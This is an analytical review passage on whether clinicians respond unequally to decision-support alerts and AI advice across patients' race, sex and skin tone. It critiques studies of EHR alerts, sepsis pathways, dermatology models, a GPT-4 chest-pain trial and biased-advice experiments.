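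Viswanadham and colleagues describe the first analysis as adjusting for both the alert and the clinician, but their methods show that they held only the alert fixed. They accounted for clinicians with clustered standard errors, which widen the margin of error because decisions by the same person tend to be alike. Clustering does not compare a clinician's Black patients with the same clinician's White patients, so the analysis could still have shown a gap like the one among Kentucky judges if Black patients had mostly seen clinicians who ignored alerts for everyone. The racial differences may also have lost statistical significance partly because the margins of error grew, and not only because the differences shrank.

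In the same analysis, the circumstances of the visit mattered far more than race. The response was 28% lower for follow-up visits, 32% lower for acute care, and 22% lower in the later of the two years. It also fell by about 3% with each hour of the working day.

In the simpler analysis, clinicians acted on alerts for women about 6% less often than on alerts for men, or roughly one fewer action in every 18 visits. A separate model that adjusted for the alert's broad category produced almost the same estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from less than 1% to about 11%. The evidence for a small gap against women is stronger than the evidence for a racial gap, but it does not establish that clinicians responded differently to identical alerts, because alerts in the same category can be quite different. Relative to preventive-care alerts, women were 12 times as likely as men to receive screening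 alerts, and the screening alerts for women may well have recommended different tests from those for men.

### Which alerts appear for whom

The New York researchers found much larger differences in the alerts themselves. They compared how often each category appeared relative to preventive-care alerts, adjusting for age, illness, type of visit and other factors. For medication alerts, the ratio for Black patients compared with White patients was 0.45, so if White patients received 20 medication alerts for every 100 preventive-care alerts, similar Black patients would receive nine. The ratio for Hispanic patients was 0.38. Black patients received relatively more alerts about chronic disease (1.31) and social needs such as housing or food (2.48).

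These ratios do not show which patients needed an alert. Someone who takes fewer drugs should receive fewer medication alerts, and women should receive more alerts about cervical screening. But alerts about social needs appeared less often, relative to preventive-care alerts, for patients from more socially vulnerable areas. This is harder to reconcile with good targeting, because those patients would seem to be the people the alerts were meant for.

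The mix of alerts affects how often clinicians appear to respond to each group. By the model's estimate, clinicians acted on social-needs alerts less than 1% as often as on preventive-care alerts. Suppose they act on none of the social-needs alerts and 15% of all others, for every patient. If social-needs alerts make up 4% of group A's alerts and 10% of group B's, clinicians will act on 14.4% of A's alerts and 13.5% of B's. B's rate is about 6% lower, even though clinicians respond to each type of alert equally often in both groups.

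Viswanadham and colleagues tried to measure this route with a mediation analysis, which splits an association into a direct part and an indirect part that runs through another variable, here the category of alert. The indirect part was not statistically significant for most racial groups. But for race and social-needs alerts, the estimated coefficient was 65, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 18 followed by 27 zeros.

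The enormous positive effect probably arose because one group received almost none of these alerts. The method multiplies two coefficients, one for how race affects the category of alert and one for how the category affects the response. The second was −5.341, so the first must have been about −12.2. On the model's logarithmic scale, that corresponds to a ratio of almost zero, which is what the researchers report for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. When a group has no alerts of some kind, the data place no lower limit on the first coefficient, and multiplying a very large negative number by another negative number gives a very large positive one.

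The researchers warn that the estimate may reflect an unstable model, but also suggest that social-needs alerts may be "a key driver" of unequal use. The estimate can't support that suggestion. The indirect effect for women, which would cut the odds of a response by about 69%, was estimated with the same method, so it may also be unreliable.

The preprint's abstract emphasizes clinicians' bias more than the adjusted results justify. The researchers write there that the direct effects are "consistent with interpersonal bias", but they omit the finding that no racial or ethnic group differed significantly once they compared the same alerts. In the discussion, they write more carefully that race was "not strongly associated with alert response" after adjustment. Someone who read only the abstract could easily conclude that the study had found racial bias in how clinicians respond.

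### Treatment when no alert appears

Alert logs cover only patients who had an alert, so they leave out any unequal treatment of other patients. One study of sepsis in children, in which a life-threatening reaction to infection needs rapid treatment, suggests that clinicians treated patients with an alert equally but others unequally. The study covered 97,338 visits to a children's emergency department between June 2016 and May 2017, including 56,863 by Black children and 23,008 by White children. Staff could start the treatment pathway after a two-stage electronic alert that led to a team huddle, or on their own judgement without one.

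| White children compared with Black children | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Had a positive second-stage alert | 2.4 | 2.1 to 2.8 |
| Started on the pathway by either route | 1.4 | 1.02 to 2.1 |
| Started on the pathway within the alert | 0.93 | 0.62 to 1.4 |
| Started on the pathway when no alert appeared | 3.4 | 1.8 to 6.4 |

All four ratios account for high-risk medical conditions, sex, age and insurance. White children were somewhat more likely to be treated overall. The difference was not significant within the alert but was large outside it, and the researchers concluded that the alert reduced racial differences compared with clinical judgement alone.

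The difference between the last two ratios is unlikely to be due to chance, but the alert may not have caused it. The children it missed differed from those it flagged and may have had subtler signs of illness, which would have left more to individual judgement.

Two-stage sepsis alerts for children typically begin with abnormal vital signs, such as a fast heart rate. The second stage depends on what staff enter after examining the child, such as poor circulation, confusion or a serious underlying illness. If this alert worked the same way, the ratio of 2.4 for second-stage alerts may partly reflect how staff assessed the children, so some bias in the response could have entered before the alert was complete. The White children who came to this hospital may also have been sicker in ways the adjustment did not capture.

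The four ratios also leave it unclear what "no difference within the alert" means. Every treated child reached the pathway either through the alert or without it, so the overall ratio should lie between the ratios for the two routes. If the 0.93 compares only children who had a positive second-stage alert, White children would have been about 2.2 times as likely to be treated through the alert (2.4 × 0.93), and the overall ratio could not be as low as 1.4.

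The numbers are more consistent if the 0.93 compares all White children with all Black children. Then White children had more second-stage alerts, but each alert was less likely to lead to treatment. The alert may have produced more false alarms for White children, or staff may have acted on it more readily for Black children. This is only a rough check, because adjusted odds ratios do not combine exactly, but equal treatment within the alert could well result from two offsetting differences.

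### Alerts that leave more or less to the clinician

Among patients aged 15 to 21 in six paediatric emergency departments, a racial gap in testing for chlamydia and gonorrhoea persisted with one kind of alert and disappeared with another (Pickett, Cafferty and colleagues, 2025, *Mitigation of Racial and Ethnic Differences in Chlamydia and Gonorrhea Testing*). Before the hospitals introduced any alerts, Black patients had about twice the odds of being tested as White patients (odds ratio 2.10). US guidelines recommend screening all sexually active women under 25 every year, so the gap may reflect too little testing of White patients as well as too much testing of others.

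Patients answered questions about their sexual health on a tablet. In one phase of the study, the software used the answers to estimate each patient's risk and alerted the clinician if the patient was sexually active. The clinician was supposed to discuss testing and order it if the patient agreed. Black patients who had this alert still had about twice the odds of being tested (odds ratio 2.09, confidence interval 1.60 to 2.72).

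In the other phase, patients learned from the tablet why testing matters and indicated whether they wanted it. Clinicians saw an alert showing only that the patient had requested a test. They tested patients with this alert at similar rates across all racial and ethnic groups, a significant change from the period before alerts (P = 0.01). Racial and ethnic differences remained among patients without an alert.

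The persistent gap in the first phase looks like clinicians responding unequally to the same alert, and it is the closest thing to direct evidence of this in these hospital studies. But the gap could have other causes. The alert covered two levels of risk, and the analysis adjusted for hospital, age and gender but not for risk level or symptoms. Some groups of patients may also have declined the test more often.

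Pickett and colleagues think the second alert worked because it left less room for clinicians' judgement. It also changed which patients were compared, since everyone with an alert had already asked for a test. The gap could have closed because the alert bypassed clinicians' bias, or because clinicians before it had been following patients' wishes, which differed between groups.

The result also applies to relatively few patients. Only a small proportion completed the survey, and clinicians tested between 7.4% and 7.7% of all patients in every phase. Staff did not offer the tablet to all groups equally, so some patients were less likely to trigger an alert.

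### What null results in alert logs can exclude

The Alabama and New York studies make a large, general racial bias in responses to these alerts unlikely. If clinicians throughout either system had acted on alerts twice as often for White patients as for Black patients, the difference would almost certainly have shown up in millions of records. There could still be smaller gaps, or large ones limited to a few clinicians or kinds of alert.

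*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers. Acceptance did not differ significantly by race (P = 0.2), but only two of the alerts were for Black patients. Clinicians accepted both, and accepted 63% of the alerts for White patients. Two acceptances out of two are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 16% to 100%, so the study can't rule out a large difference between the two groups.

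The same data are more informative about sex. Clinicians accepted 64% of alerts for women and 60% for men, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 8 percentage points. For these alerts, a gap against women as large as the 6% relative difference in New York is therefore unlikely. Acceptance varied much more by specialty, from 43% in rheumatology to 96% in emergency care, so differences in which clinics each group attends could easily have a larger effect than a gap of this size.

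Differences in how sick patients are can also create or hide a gap in override rates between groups. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* reports on 102,887 alerts in an academic emergency department, where clinicians overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least severely ill. If a tenth of one group's alerts were for the least sick patients instead of the sickest, its override rate would be about one percentage point higher, which is roughly the gap in Alabama. Conversely, if group B's patients are sicker than group A's, clinicians should override fewer of B's alerts, so equal override rates would be a reason for concern.

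Equal override rates also don't show that clinicians override the right alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found that the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. Suppose clinicians override 80 of every 100 alerts in both groups, and that every alert they accept is correct:

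| Per 100 alerts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 20 | 20 |
| Overridden appropriately | 72 | 48 |
| Overridden by mistake | 8 | 32 |
| Correct alerts acted on | 20 of 28 (71%) | 20 of 52 (38%) |

An audit of override rates would show no difference between the groups, although clinicians miss four times as many correct alerts in group B. To detect this disparity, a hospital would have to check a sample of charts from each group and judge whether each override was justified. This is feasible, because the review found that trained assessors agree well on such judgements, but none of the studies of race described here reports doing it.

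The logs are often incomplete. In the New York data, more than 60% of alerts had no information about how they were resolved, so the researchers could not always tell whether a clinician or the software had acted. The data also lacked the clinicians' race and most patients' insurance details. Errors caused by incomplete logs could create a false difference between groups if they affected one group more than another. If they affected all groups equally, they would tend to make real differences look smaller.

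### Responses to machine-learning scores

A rule-based alert usually comes with a reason that a clinician can check, such as a missed vaccination. A machine-learning score may combine hundreds of facts about a patient, which makes it harder to check. Clinicians might therefore defer to it more, or trust it less, so the results from Alabama and New York may not apply to machine-learning scores.

*Machine Learning Approaches to Predict 6-Month Mortality Among Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Manz and colleagues, 2019) is one of the few hospital studies to record clinicians' reactions to an algorithm's risk score. The researchers used the records of 26,525 patients to build models that predict death within six months, aiming to prompt earlier conversations about patients' goals and their wishes for end-of-life care. In October 2018, they tried an early version of one model at a community practice.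 Every week for four weeks, they gave 15 clinicians a printed list of patients with a predicted risk of at least 30% and asked which ones were suitable for such a conversation.

Clinicians assessed 171 of the 328 appointments on the lists and judged 100 patients suitable. The average predicted risk was 67% for those patients and 64% for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.15). So among flagged patients, predicted risk had little to do with whom the clinicians chose.

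Clinicians must have relied on other information, and some of it was probably good. Parikh and colleagues mention that a clinician might have known that a patient or family did not want the conversation that week. Clinicians may also have recognised cases where the model was wrong. But when clinicians are free to use their own judgment, they may also rely on stereotypes, for instance about which families are willing to discuss death.

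The researchers did not report the survey answers by race, so it is unclear whether stereotypes played a part. A breakdown by race would probably not have settled the question. About 16% of the patients used to build the models were Black. If the share was the same among the 171 patients, about 28 were Black, and the difference between them and the others would have had a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

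Clinicians also left 157 listed appointments unassessed. Patients who are never assessed may miss the conversation, just like those a clinician judges unsuitable, so comparing only completed answers could overlook part of any gap. Because the lists included only high-risk patients, the survey doesn't show whom the clinicians would have chosen without the model.

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have used hospital records to test whether clinicians respond differently to a machine-learning score depending on the patient's race, sex or language. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* (2026) cites a review in which only 5 of 84 studies of surgical decision support included an equity analysis.

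When researchers check for bias, they tend to examine the model's scores. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) includes a fairness audit of a commercial model at several hospitals. The model's performance in each group depended closely on how common sepsis was in that group. Beyond this, the audit found no sign that the model worked much better or worse for patients of a particular age, sex, race or ethnicity. But few of the flagged patients had sepsis, even when the researchers simulated an eight-hour pause between alerts. Clinicians using the model would therefore have to decide which alerts to take seriously, and an audit of the scores does not show whether they would decide the same way for every patient.

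## When a fair model helps some patients more than others

A model can be equally accurate for two groups of patients and still improve care more for one of them, even if the clinicians using it hold no stereotype about either group. Clinicians must judge whether each suggestion is right, and they may find this harder for some patients than for others. The best evidence comes from an online experiment on skin disease that Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) describe in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*.

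### The dermatology experiment

The researchers recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians from 39 countries, as well as some trainees and other doctors. Participants diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, much as doctors do when a patient sends a picture with little explanation. The 364 images covered 46 diseases, but most showed one of eight, including atopic dermatitis (eczema), Lyme disease and a rare lymphoma of the skin. About a third of the images showed dark skin, which the researchers defined as the two darkest types on a six-point scale.

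For each image, participants typed up to three diagnoses, starting with the most likely. If the model's diagnosis differed from theirs, the website displayed it, and participants could ignore it, add it to their list or make it their first diagnosis. Afterwards they learned the correct answer. The instructions included a warning that the model was imperfect but did not give its accuracy.

On the eight main diseases, the model was correct for 58% of images of dark skin and 56% of images of light skin, so it was fair in the sense that it was about equally accurate for both. About half of the participants instead saw suggestions from an artificially improved version, in which the researchers had changed 65% of the original model's wrong answers to right ones. This raised its accuracy to 82% on dark skin and 84% on light skin. The original network is now dated, but the study is still relevant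 because it examined how physicians reacted to suggestions.

The main analysis covers the 296 dermatologists and 350 primary-care physicians who passed an attention check and completed at least ten images. For the eight main diseases, the original model's suggestions raised the share of correct first diagnoses from 27% to 36% among dermatologists and from 13% to 22% among primary-care physicians. Scores were low partly because participants had only one photograph per case and no list of possible answers.

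Before seeing any suggestion, dermatologists were five percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin, and primary-care physicians were three points less accurate. The suggestions widened the gap among primary-care physicians by five points (P = 0.008) but did not significantly widen it among dermatologists.

### Correct suggestions that went unused

One possible explanation from Groh and colleagues is that the model's suggestion makes physicians consider a disease they may be unable to rule out, and generalists know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin.

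It is unlikely that this result came mainly from generalists accepting too many wrong suggestions for dark skin. When the model was wrong, its suggestions lowered generalists' first-diagnosis accuracy by only 1.2 points, which could be due to chance. Physicians replaced a correct first diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of these cases.

The gap also widened by five points (P = 0.048) when the researchers counted an answer as correct if the right disease appeared anywhere in the list, including as an accepted suggestion. Accepting a wrong suggestion adds a disease to the list and removes none, so it can't lower this score. The gap must therefore have widened either because generalists accepted fewer correct suggestions for dark skin, or because the model offered fewer for the dark-skin images that generalists had got wrong.

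A model can be equally accurate for two groups of patients but more useful for one, because some of its correct advice matches what physicians had already concluded. Suppose a model is right about 57 of 100 images in each of two groups, A and B. If physicians have already diagnosed five of those 57 correctly in group A and 11 in group B, the model can correct 52 mistakes in A but only 46 in B.

The first possibility is closer to the researchers' explanation. Lyme disease typically causes a red or pink bull's-eye rash on light skin, but on darker skin the rash may look brown, black, purple or off-white. A generalist who sees Lyme disease suggested for a light-skinned patient may recognise the rash and abandon an earlier guess. With a dark-skinned patient, the same doctor may have no good way to choose between the two diagnoses.

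The table uses invented acceptance rates to show how large a difference in acceptance would roughly reproduce the published results for primary-care physicians. It assumes that the model was right equally often about the images these physicians had got wrong, and that its wrong suggestions did no harm.

| | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct without help | 14% | 11% |
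| Model correct when the physician is wrong | 57% | 57% |
| Correct suggestions that the physician puts first | 22% | 11% |
| First diagnosis correct with help | 25% | 17% |

In this example, generalists use correct suggestions half as often for dark skin as for light skin, and the accuracy gap between the two groups grows from three points to eight. Diagnosis still improves for both groups. Withdrawing the model would restore the smaller gap but make diagnosis worse for everyone, and Groh and colleagues leave open how to weigh gains in accuracy against fairness. Keeping the model is clearly better if one patient's diagnosis has no effect on another's care. The choice is harder if diagnoses determine who gets a scarce specialist appointment, because better diagnosis of light-skinned patients could move them ahead of others in the queue.

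### Unequal skill as the cause

Two results from the experiment suggest a difference in skill. Primary-care physicians who saw mostly or only White patients were seven percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin, counting all three of their diagnoses (P = 0.009). Two-thirds of primary-care physicians said they had too little training in diagnosing skin disease in patients of colour, compared with one-third of dermatologists.

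The gap also depended on the disease. Among generalists, it was large for atopic dermatitis, Lyme disease and pityriasis rosea. Dermatologists did better on dark skin for one disease, lichen planus, whose classic violet colour is more common on dark skin, though the difference was not statistically significant. General hostility toward dark-skinned patients would not easily produce this pattern, but the experiment did not measure attitudes, so prejudice may have contributed.

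A later review, *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones* (Ding, Chin and colleagues, 2026), found similarly mixed results across 16 studies of physicians and medical students. Accuracy was lower for darker skin in 11 studies, higher in three and not significantly different in two. Some conditions were easier to recognise on darker skin, including tinea versicolor, a fungal infection that changes the skin's pigment. The assessors' own skin type did not significantly affect their performance.

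The review rates the certainty of this evidence as very low. None of the studies took place where most patients have dark skin, so they can't separate the effect of lack of practice from the effects of diseases being harder to see on dark skin or of textbooks teaching doctors to look for redness. In one study, students did better on darker skin after their medical school had added many more images of it to the curriculum. This suggests that practice matters, although such studies have not followed students long enough to show whether the improvement lasts.

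Physicians who know they diagnose skin disease less accurately on dark skin have good reason to rely more on a model for those patients if it is equally accurate across skin tones. Generalists seem to have had some sense of this weakness, since before seeing the model's suggestion they were 4.4 percentage points more likely to refer dark-skinned patients to a dermatologist than light-skinned ones (P = 0.012). Yet the model helped them less with dark-skinned patients than with light-skinned ones.

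If generalists passed over correct suggestions more often for dark skin, they were not warranted in discounting them, because the suggestions were no less accurate for dark skin. This would count as bias in the response, even without ill will. It also differs from the selective adherence that researchers looked for in the Dutch experiments, because a doctor with no expectations about dark-skinned patients could still fail to recognise their rashes. Training such a doctor to notice stereotypes would not reduce the gap.

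### The order of the buttons

Groh and colleagues also randomised the order of the three buttons. Some participants saw the button for making the suggestion their first diagnosis at the top and the button for keeping their own list at the bottom, while others saw the reverse. The order made no significant difference to whether they accepted suggestions at all. But when the first-diagnosis button was at the bottom, participants used it nine percentage points less often and added the suggestion lower on their list nine points more often.

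With that layout, first-diagnosis accuracy was 12 points lower for dermatologists and seven points lower for primary-care physicians. The order of the buttons affected accuracy about as much as the original model's help, which had added nine points for each group. The button order did not significantly change the accuracy gap between light and dark skin.

The layout could affect patients whose doctor treats the first diagnosis on the list and waits, because that doctor may miss the right disease. It would matter less to patients whose doctor tests for every disease listed, since that doctor will find the right one in either position.

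### Whether a more accurate model closes the gap

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, including Groh, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 153 primary-care physicians. Each physician judged 12 cases with help from a model that was right about 79% of the time. The share of correct first diagnoses rose about 21 points from 11.5%, and the gap between light and dark skin fell from 4.6 points to 2.9.

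Neither gap was statistically significant by the researchers' tests. The 95% confidence interval for the gap with the model's help runs from about −2 to 8 points, so the model could have removed the gap or made it considerably wider. Still, the result shows that a model's help need not widen a skin-tone gap as much as the first experiment might suggest.

Xu and colleagues write that the gap in the earlier experiment also shrank when primary-care physicians had the artificially improved model, and grew only with the original one. They conclude that the model's accuracy matters a great deal, and suggest that physicians may be more likely to adopt a weaker model's wrong predictions in difficult cases, such as images of dark skin. This can't explain why the gap widened on the measure that counted the whole list, where wrong suggestions could do no damage.

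Trust may be a better explanation. For 236 images, the original and improved models made identical suggestions, but primary-care physicians changed their lists in 54% of diagnoses with the original model and 61% with the improved one. They had presumably learned from the feedback how good their model was. The more physicians trust a model, the less their decisions depend on their own ability to recognise the disease. A physician who adopted every suggestion would be as accurate as the model, with the same small difference in accuracy between skin tones.

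Deference could therefore make diagnosis more equal if the model is accurate and fair. In another part of the study by Xu and colleagues, 623 people without medical training tried to tell melanoma from harmless moles. Help from a fair model reduced their skin-tone gap from 3.3 points to 1.7, but they also accepted its wrong answers. When a language model explained those wrong answers in plain words, their accuracy fell by 21 points.

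Wrong predictions barely affected the primary-care physicians. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes Xu's explanation that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the model against their training. This protects patients from the model's errors, but only as well as the training allows. A doctor who has rarely seen a disease on dark skin has less basis for accepting a correct prediction or rejecting a wrong one.

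Skin models are also not usually as fair across skin tones as the one Groh and colleagues used. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies, found that accuracy tended to be higher for lighter skin. If a model's advice is worse for dark-skinned patients, clinicians could not remove the gap by trusting it more.

### The chest-pain trial

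Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, found no such difference in who benefited. They showed 50 American physicians a video of an actor playing a patient in a clinic. Half the physicians, chosen at random, saw a White man, and the other half saw a Black woman reading the same script. The patient was overweight, had felt oddly tired and short of breath after a walk, and had a father who'd had a heart attack in his early 60s. The physicians also saw an electrocardiogram with subtle changes. They did not know that other participants saw a different patient.

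The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about urgency, risk and treatment. After each answer, they consulted GPT-4, then a leading language model, and could change that answer. They all read the same prepared GPT-4 response for the first two questions, but could ask it whatever they liked for the last two.

| Average share of correct answers | White man | Black woman |
|---|---|---|
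| Before GPT-4's advice | 47% | 63% |
| After GPT-4's advice | 65% | 80% |

Both groups gained about 18 points, and the difference between the gains was not significant (P = 0.88). Much of the improvement came from the first question, which only 12% of physicians initially answered correctly. The correct answer was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department, but most physicians preferred an urgent stress test within two or three days.

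Goh and colleagues conclude that the advice improved accuracy without introducing or worsening bias. Physicians were more accurate about the Black woman from the start (P < 0.01), and because the gains were equal, a gap of about 15 points remained after the advice. An earlier study with the same videos had found bias in physicians' answers. The researchers can't explain the contrast but suggest that physicians may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching them over video, or that this kind of bias isn't consistent. The patients also differed in both race and sex, so opposite effects of the two could have cancelled out.

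With 25 physicians in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest difference in benefit, such as the five-point difference among primary-care physicians in the skin experiment. If individual gains had a standard deviation of half to three-quarters of a question, the trial's margin of error for the difference between groups would be about plus or minus 7 to 10 percentage points.

Still, the two experiments may not conflict. Recognising a rash on dark skin takes knowledge that many generalists lack. In the chest-pain trial, the symptoms, test results and reasons for going to an emergency department were the same for both patients, so physicians needed the same knowledge to judge the advice. If differences in clinicians' skill explain why a model helps some patients more than others, we would expect equal gains in this trial.

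The trial also used only one patient story and one version of the software. When the researchers repeated their prompts in May 2024, GPT-4 sometimes recommended the stress test instead of the emergency department. Physicians as willing to change their answers as those in the trial would then have received worse advice on the question where they most needed help. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology*, a 2026 review that describes the trial, calls the role of AI in reducing physicians' bias uncertain, which is fair given a single study of this size.

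### When the clinician writes the question

For the last two questions in the chest-pain trial, physicians chose what to enter into GPT-4, whereas a hospital's software supplies the input for an ordinary alert. Some physicians pasted in the whole case. Others asked about guidelines or described the patient in their own words, and one stated a belief about the drug nifedipine and asked GPT-4 to confirm it. Because clinicians using a conversational assistant both choose the input and react to the result, two physicians with identical patients can receive different advice from the same model.

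A clinician's opinions can change a model's answer considerably. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 difficult published cases to 21 configurations of language models. When the prompt included an expert's list of possible diagnoses, the models were on average 20.4 percentage points more likely to list the correct one. Some of that gain probably came from models repeating the expert's list, which contained the answer. When the prompt included a plausible list without the correct diagnosis, the models were 5.4 percentage points less likely to list it.

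The effect of a misleading list varied widely, from a drop of nearly 30 points for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to almost nothing for Gemini 3 Pro. Lopez and colleagues compared models, not groups of patients, but their results suggest that a model could become less accurate for patients whom clinicians diagnose less accurately. Suppose a model lists the correct diagnosis for 75% of patients by itself, 95% when the clinician has already thought of it, and 70% when the clinician has thought only of other diagnoses. If clinicians think of the correct diagnosis for 60% of patients in group A and 40% in group B, the model will list it for 85% of A and 80% of B.

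The model in this example treats the two groups identically, but its output favours group A by five points. Whether the assistant has made care more or less equal depends on the comparison. The five-point gap is smaller than the clinicians' own gap of 20 points, but the same model would have listed the diagnosis for 75% of both groups if the clinicians had not told it what they thought.

A clinician's wording can also change a model's recommendations when the medical facts stay the same. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, tested nine recent language models on invented notes about sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. One version might report that a patient "still has 10/10 pain", and another that he "is insisting" on it. A single stigmatising sentence shifted the models towards less intensive care, and more sentences shifted them further. Sentences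 doubting the patient's symptoms had the largest effect on treatment. The wording had far more effect than the patient's stated race or sex.

Some of the paired phrases differ in meaning as well as tone. In one neutral note, a patient "sometimes" needs more oxycodone than prescribed, while in the stigmatising version he "frequently" overuses it. A model could reasonably treat those as different facts, so part of the measured effect may not be bias. The researchers turned the models' step-by-step reasoning off or down for the main tests. Turning it up reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it, and asking a model to rewrite the note neutrally first worked less well.

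Such wording would produce unequal care if clinicians used it more often about some groups than others. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of health records by Mary Catherine Beach and others, which reports racial bias in how clinicians assess patients' credibility. A doctor who doubts a patient's pain could pass that doubt to the assistant, then mistake its cautious answer for an independent second opinion.

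This is hard to place on either side of the usual distinction. The output is biased, but the bias comes from the clinician and precedes the output. Researchers can separate the possible causes by changing one thing at a time:

| What they keep the same | What they vary | What a difference reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of the prompt | The patient's stated group | Bias in the model |
| The medical facts given to clinicians | The patient's group, letting clinicians write the prompts | Unequal questions |
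| The answer shown to clinicians | The patient's group | Unequal responses |

The prepared answers in the chest-pain trial were a test of the last kind. The open conversations mixed unequal questions with unequal responses. The 18-point gains combine both parts of the trial. Goh and colleagues also found that GPT-4 made similar suggestions during the study period whether or not the prompt mentioned the patient's race or sex.

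Most research has tested only the model. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 24 studies published by July 2024, 22 of which found some demographic bias. Many of the models in those studies are now obsolete, but *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, a 2026 audit of 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays, found that changing only the race and sex in the prompt still altered the recommendations.

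Whether and how a prompt mentions race may depend on the clinician who writes it. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) tests stated race separately from race implied by a name, because a model might treat the two differently. A clinician who pastes in a note with the patient's name and one who types "a 50-year-old Black man" could therefore get different advice about the same person. To investigate unequal advice from an assistant, a hospital would need to keep the clinicians' questions as well as the answers.

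## When clinicians follow a biased model

When clinicians follow a biased model's suggestions, they carry its bias into patients' treatment. They can prevent this only by recognising which suggestions are wrong. If the model is fair, patients lose out when clinicians disregard its correct suggestions.

Responding to every patient's output in the same way does not correct a model's bias. In the earlier example, the model flagged 200 patients in group A and 150 in group B, and clinicians who acted on 80% of the flags in each group left a gap of 40 treatments. If they came to trust the model completely and acted on every flag, the gap would grow to 50. An auditor who compared how often clinicians acted on flags in each group would find no bias in either case.

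*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the mistakes that automation bias causes into errors of commission, where clinicians follow wrong advice despite contradictory information, and errors of omission, where they fail to act because the software did not prompt them. A model that overrates a group's risk leads to errors of commission. A model that underrates the risk, like the cost model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, leads to errors of omission, which are probably harder to catch because there is no alert to question.

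### How often clinicians accept wrong advice

Estimates of how much a wrong suggestion lowers accuracy vary widely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These drops combine the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice.

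*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found an automation bias rate of about 7%, counting only errors that participants were unlikely to make without the software. The mammogram figures also include mistakes that radiologists would have made anyway. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors more severe. The researchers saw few such errors, so they could have missed an effect on frequency.

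The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions for labelling data. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. People with more favourable attitudes toward AI also corrected fewer mistakes.

Doctors in ordinary practice may be less suggestible. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot that supported referrals to specialists. The researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes whether the chatbot had assisted with the consultation, and did little better than guessing (P = 0.81). They call this compelling evidence that doctors did not adopt its content directly. It is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weak evidence about whether doctors accepted rare mistakes. If the chatbot had been wrong about 2% of patients and doctors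 had accepted every error, the notes as a whole would have looked almost the same.

### Police or medical help

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the advice is biased against particular groups. The participants were 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada and 516 people without clinical expertise. Each read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police, with instructions to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether each summary described him as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

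One group of participants received no advice. The others saw the output of a language model, either as a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). For half of these participants, the model was much more likely to suggest calling the police for African-American and Muslim men. The researchers created this bias by training GPT-2, an early language model, on just 2,000 short sentences.

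The table gives the results for clinicians. An odds ratio above 1 means they called the police more often for the group named. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Advice | African-American men | Muslim men | Effect of advice to call the police |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 (0.60 to 1.17) | 0.85 (0.60 to 1.20) | – |
| Unbiased recommendation | 0.72 (0.50 to 1.04) | 0.98 (0.67 to 1.44) | 2.74 |
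| Biased recommendation | 1.54 (1.06 to 2.25) | 1.49 (1.01 to 2.21) | 2.82 |
| Unbiased flag | 0.99 (0.69 to 1.41) | 1.01 (0.70 to 1.47) | 1.57 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 (0.76 to 1.65) | 0.79 (0.53 to 1.18) | 0.87 |

Without advice, clinicians showed no measurable bias. When they received biased recommendations, their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for Caucasian men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion was not mentioned. For example, if they called the police for 30% of Caucasian men, they would call for about 40% of African-American men. Clinical expertise gave little protection against the biased advice, since the ratios for non-clinicians were 1.55 and 1.72.

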